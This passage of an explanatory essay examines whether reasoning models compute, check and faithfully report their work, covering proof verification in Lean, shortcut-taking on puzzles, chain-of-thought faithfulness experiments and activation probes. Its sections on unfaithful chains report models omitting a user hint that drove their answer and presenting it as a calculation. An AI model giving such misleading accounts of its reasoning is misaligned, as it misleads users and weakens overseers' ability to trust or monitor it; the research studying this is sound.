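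Other results come closer to testing the model. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean might have verified the work, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI answered that humans don't use Lean when they reason. In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, which Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

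A model that made one mistake in every hundred steps and never noticed would almost never complete a long proof without Lean. Either the steps were far more reliable than that, or the agents caught their mistakes, perhaps by deriving results a second time, comparing many attempts, or noticing that a line looked odd. The finished proof would be the same in each case.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the October manuscripts and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A sign error resembles the 112 in "17 × 6 = 112", because a line of algebra looks about as plausible with a plus as with a minus. The model's checks, if it made any, missed this error.

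However, three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish an error rate, because OpenAI made them within a day and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without it "could have issues". The choice of what to publish also matters. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems the model behind the August results had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI published statistics on attempted problems.

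Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the accompanying papers state that there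 are infinitely many.

Models can also check proofs. In November Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Analytic verification should make this kind of work possible, but a model that flags problems in every long proof would have flagged this one too, so one would also need to know how often the same models flag problems in correct proofs.

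### Matching answers with different criteria

Outside mathematics, models can agree with experts without working as the experts do. Quattrociocchi's experiment on news credibility, which predates the more general argument about plausibility, is a good example. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the text of the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, all long since superseded. The prompt did not define reliability. Loru and colleagues compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against written criteria. (A version in the journal PNAS later in 2025 covered six models.)

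The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of these unreliable. Loru and colleagues also asked each model for keywords explaining its ratings. For unreliable sites, the models often gave "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", and the words they picked from the homepages included "trump" and "deep state". For reliable sites, they gave phrases such as "neutral tone" and "local news". All three models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right.

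The keywords are weak evidence of the models' criteria, since a model can produce a sensible explanation that had no part in its verdict. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because it suggests that something related to political content influenced the verdicts. But as Loru and colleagues acknowledge, a homepage may not reveal some of what NewsGuard considers, such as a site's policy on corrections. The models could hardly have applied NewsGuard's criteria to information they did not have, so the experiment does not show that they would ignore those criteria if they had that information.

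Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found a similar mismatch on puzzles designed to test reasoning. Melanie Mitchell's group studied visual analogy puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models did very well but sometimes relied on "surface-level 'shortcuts'". An invented puzzle shows how that can happen. Each picture contains two shapes made of colored squares, and the intended rule is to keep the taller one. A solver that keeps the shape with more squares gets every test item right:

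| Picture | Shape A | Shape B | Keep the taller | Keep the one with more squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 5 high, 9 squares | 3 high, 4 squares | A | A |
| Test 2 | 2 high, 2 squares | 4 high, 7 squares | B | B |
| Test 3 | 6 high, 6 squares | 5 high, 5 squares | A | A |
| Outside the test | 6 high, 6 squares | 3 high, 9 squares | A | B |

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. A perfect score on the three test items is consistent with both rules, and a fourth item can distinguish them only if the test's designer has thought of the shortcut. There are usually too many possible shortcuts to test them all. There are about 78.6 million claims of the form a × b = c, where a and b have two digits and c lies between 100 and 9,801, so a test with 10,000 items covers only about one in 8,000 of them.

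Even testing every claim would not show which procedure produced the answers. A program that multiplies and a program that looks up each product in a stored table would give the same answers on all 78.6 million claims. Similarly, the modular-addition network's answers to its training pairs did not show that it had changed from memorizing to computing.

Correct answers can sometimes rule out a lookup table because the table would be too big for the model to store. There are 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, about 700 times as many as gpt-oss-120b has weights. If the model multiplied randomly chosen pairs correctly, it could not be reading the products from a complete table. It could still be combining several partial methods, and its answers would not show which ones.

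### Changing the problem

Researchers can narrow the options by changing a problem in ways that should affect one procedure but not another. The simplest change is to make the problem harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers reported that reasoning models suffered "complete accuracy collapse". Quanta Magazine said this happened in surprisingly simple conditions. Many people took it as evidence that the models did not really reason. Bubeck told the magazine that the results were wrong, that they came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue".

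That makes the paper a poor guide to models in late 2026, but we can't tell what changed just from the fact that the problem has disappeared. Newer models may have learned the general procedure. Kambhampati suggests instead that models can follow steps like those in their training only up to a limit, and that this limit is higher in newer models. The two explanations make the same predictions for any problem within the new limit.

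The original failure was also ambiguous, because a solver's accuracy can collapse on long problems even when it follows the right procedure. If it makes an error on average once every thousand steps, it will complete 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never.

Another approach is to keep the difficulty the same and vary the details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions, such as counting objects in a picture or rearranging letters. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, for 16 correct answers in total.

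On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When all 16 answers to a question had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop was inevitable because small error rates add up over repeated tries. But if Astra's errors had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% means it would have gotten all 16 answers right on only about 70% of questions. It reached 92.4% because its errors clustered on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

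Models often failed questions closely related to ones they could answer. Across the top 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 runs, but failed the other three questions in only 11 runs combined. A solver that applied one reliable procedure to all four questions should not produce this pattern, so the result counts against reasoning in the strict sense on that task.

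The procedure may not have been at fault, however. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and a model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph can answer wrongly even if it reasons well. On families of text-only questions, the top nine models reached 83% to 97% by the same 16-answer standard. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on simple questions in general. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve.

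Altered versions of famous problems test for recall more directly, because a model that recites the textbook answer to a riddle will fail when the riddle's key constraint changes. In 8% of the wrong answers, models solved the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. Here the models clearly gave a plausible answer rather than one that fit the question. People make this kind of mistake too, and three of four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

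A false premise is one kind of misleading cue, and a plausible wrong answer is another. A sharper test of answer-checking would compare two false claims, one more plausible than the other, such as "17 × 6 = 112" and "17 × 6 = 9". A model that accepts 112 and rejects 9 is probably judging by how plausible the answer looks. If it rejects both, its verdict does not depend on plausibility, but it may depend on another cue, such as whether the product is a multiple of 3. Passing an altered riddle is also inconclusive if the model has seen many altered riddles in training, because it may have learned to expect a twist.

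When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, so that it wrote less, its score on mathematical and algorithmic families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision families fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The model probably doesn't just recall its answers to the mathematical questions, since recall should need little extra text.

A wrong answer can follow a correct derivation. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model derived the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have concluded that the model could not carry out the procedure.

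## Whether written reasoning reports the computation

In Kelly and colleagues' 42 cases, a model derived the right result and then wrote a different answer. Such visible mismatches are unusual. More often the text and the answer agree, which doesn't show whether the model used the written steps to reach the answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6 in writing, as 60 plus 42. The chain is faithful if the model reached 102 through those steps, but unfaithful if it recalled 102 immediately and wrote the steps because worked solutions usually contain them, even though every line is true.

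### Three explanations of why the text helps

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sets out three hypotheses about why models do better when they write before answering:

| Hypothesis | What does most of the work | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The meaning of the written steps | Changing a step changes the answer to match, and filler of the same length doesn't help |
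| Hidden states | Activations, which the text reports only in part | Answers often form before or apart from the text, and changing the activations changes them |
| Extra computation | The additional processing that more tokens allow | Any method that adds as much processing helps about as much |

The first two hypotheses overlap, because a written token can only influence later tokens through the activations. They differ on whether the model needs the written words. It does if it writes "42" and then uses that token to get 102, but not if 102 is already in its activations.

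Most experiments can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because asking a model to write out its steps changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation at once. Wang proposes comparing an ordinary run with five others: one with altered text, one with altered activations, a control for each, and one that only adds computation.

In Wang's own tests, the best method depended on the task. Methods that worked on activations did best on school mathematics problems, beating the runner-up by 1.9 percentage points with equal compute. Methods that worked through text led by 2.3 points on questions that require combining several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. On the school problems, corrupting the text did less damage than disabling the relevant activations. Wang concludes that hidden states should be the default hypothesis, with exceptions.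 But the margins are small, and the lead for text was partly a result of the test design, because Wang made success on those questions depend on a written search plan.

### Dots in place of words

If written reasoning helps because it gives a model extra computation, meaningless text should help too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman at New York University tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), using a small transformer with 34 million weights. The model had to decide whether a list contained three items whose digits, added position by position, gave sums ending in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of twelve three-digit items, the model scored 66% when it answered immediately, close to guessing, and 100% when a row of dots separated the question from the answer.

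The dots help because each one has its own position in the residual stream. The model can compute all the sums in parallel, with one dot holding the sum of the first and second items and another the sum of the first and third. A later layer can then check for an item that completes a pair. Dots are less useful when each step needs the result of the previous one, as in the swapped-cups problem. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, as a written number can. A transformer with dots therefore stays within TC⁰, the complexity class that limits a single pass.

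The small model also needed training in which half of the examples spelled out the sums of pairs. Training on dots alone did not help, and dots did not improve the results of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks.

Some larger models now benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave small systems of equations to two open models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly on one task and not at all on addition. The researchers could read intermediate values from the activations at the dots. When they transplanted what the model had stored at the dots from one problem into another, the answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the first problem's answer in only 6%.

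So the filler dots held values specific to the problem, which fits the hidden-state hypothesis better than the idea that any additional processing is enough. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in successively deeper layers, much as they do when the model answers immediately, whereas with written steps each value appeared just before the model wrote it. A model's ability to compute over dots is therefore weak evidence about what it does when it writes words.

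### Training on the wrong steps

Kambhampati's group tried replacing the meaning of the text while keeping its form. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, then a log of A\*, then the path. A\* is a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each line of the log records a square and two distances, so a program can check the whole log, which is much harder with ordinary prose.

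Some models trained on correct logs. Others trained on logs that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so that they had nothing to do with the problem:

| Text between maze and path in training | Correct paths on new mazes of the same type | Share of correct paths with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not applicable |
| Log for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Log for another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

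Training on irrelevant logs helped as much as training on correct ones. With a second set of training mazes, the model trained on irrelevant logs scored 95.4% on an unfamiliar type of maze, while the model trained on correct logs scored 62.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the second model trained on correct logs from 56% to 89% on familiar mazes, but the share of its correct paths with valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought.

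Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling intermediate tokens a "reasoning trace" is dangerous because it suggests that users can see how the model works. The maze results show that text can help a model without meaning anything, but they don't show that models ignore meaningful text. A model trained on 500,000 irrelevant logs could have learned to disregard their content.

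The standard for a valid log is also very strict. On the longest test problems, only 52% of correct paths had valid logs, but those logs were over 4,000 tokens long, or about 850 operations. If a model made a mistake in one operation out of a thousand, only 43% of such logs would be free of errors. Many invalid logs might therefore come from a model that mostly followed the algorithm but made one mistake.

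### Steps that make no difference

Another approach is to take a chain that a model wrote for itself and test each step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score averages the two effects:

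score(step) = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The second test detects steps that matter but are redundant. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer 102 from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The first test alone would make the step look useless, but averaging the two drops gives the step a score of (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155.

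Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead.

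These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately afterwards, so it doesn't count how the step helps the model write a better next step. Deleting steps from the finished reasoning has the same weakness, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes.

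A check that confirms a correct answer should barely change the answer's probability, so it would score close to zero on the first test even if the model had carried it out properly. The second test is fairer to checks because there is an error for them to catch.

### Evidence that models use what they write

In other experiments, models worked out results as they wrote them. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes (small classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to predict the values of A and B at each point in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe for A was right 18% of the time and the best probe for B 51%. During the chain, both exceeded 97%. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

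The researchers then replaced activations from one problem with activations from another. Replacing them at the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing them at the original question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the latest line containing the value it needed. The model obtained 5 for B, wrote it down, and used what it had written to compute A.

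This is good evidence of a faithful chain, but the conditions made one more likely. The numbers were single digits, the models solved almost every problem, and three worked examples showed them exactly which steps to write. A model that writes freely about a harder problem might write a less faithful chain.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied a stricter test to chains of two to six lookups among invented names. They replaced the activations at one written step with those for a different name, and counted a success only if the final answer changed to the name that should follow. This happened in 76.9% of cases for Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at random positions. Editing the text itself produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, so text edits may overstate how much the model relies on its internal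 record of a step. But the tests are not quite equivalent, because an edited word stays visible to the model for the rest of the run.

The strongest evidence against the extra-computation hypothesis comes from a test that varied the text while holding its length constant. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a problem followed by a relevant reasoning chain, a chain about a different problem, or a row of dots. They also tried repeating the question up to five times. In each case they measured how well a probe could predict the correct answer from the model's activations. Dots, repeated questions and irrelevant chains did not improve the probe's accuracy, while relevant chains could raise or lower it depending on which model had written them. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received another model's chain, its probe accuracy became closer to that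 model's than to its own. The change in internal state was therefore due more to the meaning of the text than to the added computation.

The model's state before writing was also a poor predictor of whether it would get the problem right, which counts against the idea that the model just narrates an answer it already has. But a relevant chain may state the answer or rule out alternatives, and a probe can detect this whether or not the model uses it. The result also comes from a small model on logic and mathematics problems. It therefore doesn't conflict with the gains from dots in DeepSeek V3, which is almost a hundred times larger and was tested on short problems with few steps.

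Much of the disagreement between experiments may come from differences in how much the model depends on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct chain of reasoning by Google's Gemma-2-9B, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The types of error differed between these sets, but when Jia and Mu used numerical errors on difficult arithmetic, as they had on school mathematics, the model answered wrongly in 64.5% of cases. On easy problems, it usually recovered, often without mentioning the error.

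Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its written steps less as the problems got longer. The success rate fell from 68% for two lookups to 30% for six. A harder problem makes written steps more useful, but a weak model may be unable to use them.

### Approximate retrieval and how to refute it

Kambhampati has a different explanation for why text helps even when it is wrong or irrelevant. On the "approximate retrieval" view, the tokens add material to the model's context that makes a suitable answer more likely. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words barely matter. The view also explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming. Software can check answers in these fields, so training can reward whatever sequences of familiar steps lead to correct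 answers. Kambhampati adds that it would be odd for a model to describe its reasoning before answering, since describing it is harder than guessing the answer.

The maze results fit this view well, but the lookup results are evidence against at least its strongest form. If the particular words barely mattered, replacing one name with another would not so reliably produce the one answer that follows from the change. The names were made up for the experiment, so the model could not have retrieved the connections between them from its training data. A defender of the view could reply that the model retrieved the general routine of looking up a name and copying what comes next, but a routine that works for any name is close to what reasoning in the strict sense requires.

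That reply shows that no one can refute the hypothesis unless its proponents state a limit in advance. Kambhampati calls the limit on how far a model can follow familiar steps its "inference horizon". If every success beyond the expected horizon is taken to show that the horizon was further away, no result could count against the view. A fair test would be to train a model on problems of known length, such as lists of up to 20 cup swaps, and then test it on lists of 200 or 2,000. If the model relies on approximate retrieval, its error rate per swap should rise sharply somewhere past 20. A roughly constant rate would count strongly against the hypothesis, especially if researchers also found a mechanism inside the model that applied any swap to any order of cups.

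### The case against treating the chain as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask what a chain would need before a user could rely on it as an explanation. They give four conditions:

1. The steps are causally relevant, so changing one can change the answer.
2. The answer depends on the stated steps and not on some other cause.
3. The chain is complete, in that it includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
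4. The steps are sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

The fourth condition, soundness, does not belong on the list, because an honest report of bad reasoning is faithful even though it is unsound. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, but shortly afterward they call all four conditions jointly necessary.

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought often fail the other three. In the best-known evidence, researchers add a hint suggesting an answer to a question, find cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether the chain mentions the hint. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite models that make an error and later use the correct value without comment, and a model that gave a mistaken account of how it had added two numbers.

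They think researchers take this too lightly. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and it labeled 21.7% as relying on the chain as an account of the model's computation or for a claim about safety. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short text has to omit most of a model's computation. For some models, more than half of the chains that were unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Even an unmentioned hint could affect the answer through the chain, by changing which steps the model wrote.

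This reply weakens the hint test, but the omission can still mislead readers. If a model reaches an answer because a user suggested it, and the chain of thought presents the answer as the result of a calculation, a reader will trust it for the wrong reason. The omission may not matter to someone looking for the step where an error entered, but it matters to someone deciding whether the model checked the user's answer.

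The arithmetic and lookup experiments show that some chains meet the first condition and, to a large extent, the second. They don't test completeness. They rule out the claim that written reasoning is always decoration, but they don't refute the narrower claim by Barez and colleagues that a chain alone is not enough to show how a model reached its answer. A faithful chain and an unfaithful one can have identical text, so Kudo and colleagues had to look at activations to show that their chains were faithful.

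### When "let me check" is evidence of checking

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", but these phrases by themselves are poor evidence that a model is checking its work. Zhao and colleagues found that some of these checks are decorative, meaning they have little effect on the answer. When they altered numbers earlier in a chain but left a correct check in place, the model sometimes still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. Adding a vector to the activations at the check made the model use the check in up to 51% of such cases.

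Readers also disagree about what counts as a written correction. Jia and Mu took the cases in which Gemma recovered from an inserted error and had a language model judge whether Gemma had openly corrected the error or ignored it. The share of cases judged as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

Outsiders can't read the original reasoning text of the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought. OpenAI's Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain behind the unit distance proof, but the published document was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with an AI model. If a summary like this includes a checking step, readers can't tell from it what the model originally wrote or computed.

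A researcher who can edit a model's chain of thought can test its written checks directly. Suppose a model has to judge "17 × 6 = 112" and writes, "Let me check: 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, so the product is 102. The equation is wrong." This text contains a derivation and a comparison, so it is better evidence of checking than "Let me check. Yes, that's right." To find out whether the verdict depends on them, the researcher can change 42 to 52 and 102 to 112, delete the verdict, and let the model continue. If the model now accepts the equation, and does so consistently for other numbers, the written check is part of how it reaches its verdict. The model should also reject plausible wrong answers and accept correct ones when the text is unedited.

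If the model still rejects the equation after the change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have rejected 112 because the equation looked odd. Or it may have computed 102 in its activations and used that instead of the altered text. In that case it did check the answer, but not in its written reasoning.

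## Reading information out of activations

Suppose a model rejects "17 × 6 = 112" even after someone has altered its written check. To find out whether it computed 102 without writing it, researchers have to examine its activations, which are long lists of numbers. Several tools convert an activation into something a person can interpret, such as a probability, a word or a paragraph of English. With any of these tools, the output may reflect the tool's own abilities, or something that tends to accompany the information researchers are looking for, rather than the information itself.

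### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out whether activations distinguish right equations from wrong ones, a researcher runs the model on thousands of labeled equations and records the residual stream at one layer and one position, for example at the last digit. An algorithm then fits a list of weights w and a constant b, leaving the model itself unchanged. For an activation h, the probe gives the probability

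p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a 2026 paper on multiple-choice questions, uses this formula to test whether a model represents each option as right or wrong while processing it. For example, take h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2. The products are 2, −0.5 and −1, and their sum is 0.5. Adding b gives 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the probe gives a 67% chance that the equation is right.

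Researchers often report a probe's AUROC instead of its accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure is useful when most answers are correct. If 84% are, a probe that always predicts "correct" has an accuracy of 84% but an AUROC of 0.5.

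A high score on its own is weak evidence, because probes are flexible. With activations of 2,880 numbers, as in gpt-oss-120b, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for up to 2,881 examples. Researchers therefore test probes on new examples, but that isn't enough. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another safeguard, the control task. For example, a probe might predict with 90% accuracy whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each noun, so that "keys" might get label 1 and "cabinet" label 0, and keeps those labels wherever the nouns occur. No model could have learned these labels. If a new probe of the same kind still predicts them with 85% accuracy in new sentences, it has identified the nouns from the activations and memorized a label for each one. The first probe could have done the same with singular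 and plural, so its 90% accuracy shows little about how the model represents grammatical number. A probe with 88% accuracy on the real task and 52% on the control would be much better evidence.

Control tasks reveal whether a probe can memorize, but not whether it responds to the right property. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument for why accuracy can't settle this either. Let T be 1 if an equation is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be 1 if it looks familiar and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe whose score is T + 0.5 × N:

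| Equation | T | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right, unfamiliar | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Every correct equation scores above every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 1. But making an equation look familiar changes the score half as much as making it correct.

Klein found that probes can respond to an irrelevant feature that correlated with the target in their training data. Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the target and the irrelevant feature agreed 90% of the time. Some probes predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. Among equally accurate probes on Qwen, rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between positive and negative reviews. Almost all the probes that distinguished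 surgeons from nurses were near-perfect, yet changing the person's gender moved the probes' scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses on the same model. Training the probes on data without the correlation mostly removed the systematic effect, though less completely for the restaurant reviews. Removing the irrelevant feature from the activations also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

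Klein's experiments test which features of the text affect a score, not how the model uses the information. They also cover only the irrelevant features that Klein thought to name. Both limits apply to probes for correct answers. Features that accompany correctness include an easy problem, a short solution and a confident tone.

### A probe for correct answers

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) examines whether reasoning models have information about the correctness of their intermediate answers. A long chain of thought often contains several of these, since a model may reach an answer, write "wait" and try again.

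Zhang and colleagues studied six open models. Five were smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model, and the sixth was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), AIME (harder competition problems) and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The researchers split each chain of thought wherever the model wrote something like "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively", then combined the pieces so that each contained an intermediate answer. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract these answers and compare them with the correct ones. For the 8-billion-weight Llama version of R1, up to 1,000 MATH problems gave 6,259 pieces, which averaged 615 tokens.

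For each piece, the researchers recorded the last layer's activation at the final token and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right. The probes could have an extra layer of up to 32 neurons, but the selection procedure resulted in a linear probe for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 on every dataset, although their table gives 0.67 for the Llama 8B model on KnowLogic. The probe for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test contained only 25 problems. The probes' probabilities were also fairly well calibrated. The average gap between the predicted chance that an answer was right and the actual share of right answers was mostly below 10 percentage points.

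A probe trained on one kind of problem did not always work on another. These are the AUROCs for the Llama 8B model:

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

For one model, the probe trained on GSM8K was barely better than guessing on logic problems, though for the other five it scored 0.60 to 0.73. If a model stored the result of a check in one general form, a probe trained on arithmetic should have worked better on logic. But transfer from logic to arithmetic was much better, so the two do seem to share part of the signal.

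The signal also appeared before the answer. Zhang and colleagues applied probes at earlier points in the text leading up to each intermediate answer, using the Llama 8B model on MATH. Accuracy was 14 points below its peak a tenth of the way through the text. It rose quickly at the beginning, changed little in the middle and rose again just before the answer, where it peaked at 79%. These accuracies are hard to judge because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on the training problems were right. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers, also increased as the answer approached.

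Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the model should stop, accepting the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama 8B model generated 24% fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2% of problems right, compared with 88.6% when it ran to the end. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens without reducing accuracy. When the model instead stopped after a fixed number of answers, it got about 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% using the probe at a similar number of tokens. The researchers conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it".

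### A check, or signs of an easy problem?

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a probe can predict which answers are right without detecting anything about the answers. If a model gets 90 of 100 easy problems right and 30 of 100 hard ones, a probe that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones would reach an AUROC of 0.81, about as high as many of the results that Zhang and colleagues report. But it would do no better than guessing at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same problem.

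Problem difficulty could also explain the token savings. On an easy problem, the first answer is usually right, so stopping there is safe. A probe that detected difficulty would stop the model early on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones, so it would also beat a rule that always stops after the same number of answers.

Activations contain information about difficulty. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) took activations after a model had read a question but before it had generated any tokens. Linear probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the model's own stated confidence. The probe score also correlated with how often models answered "I don't know". The model had not yet written an answer to check, so the probes detected something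 more like an expectation of success.

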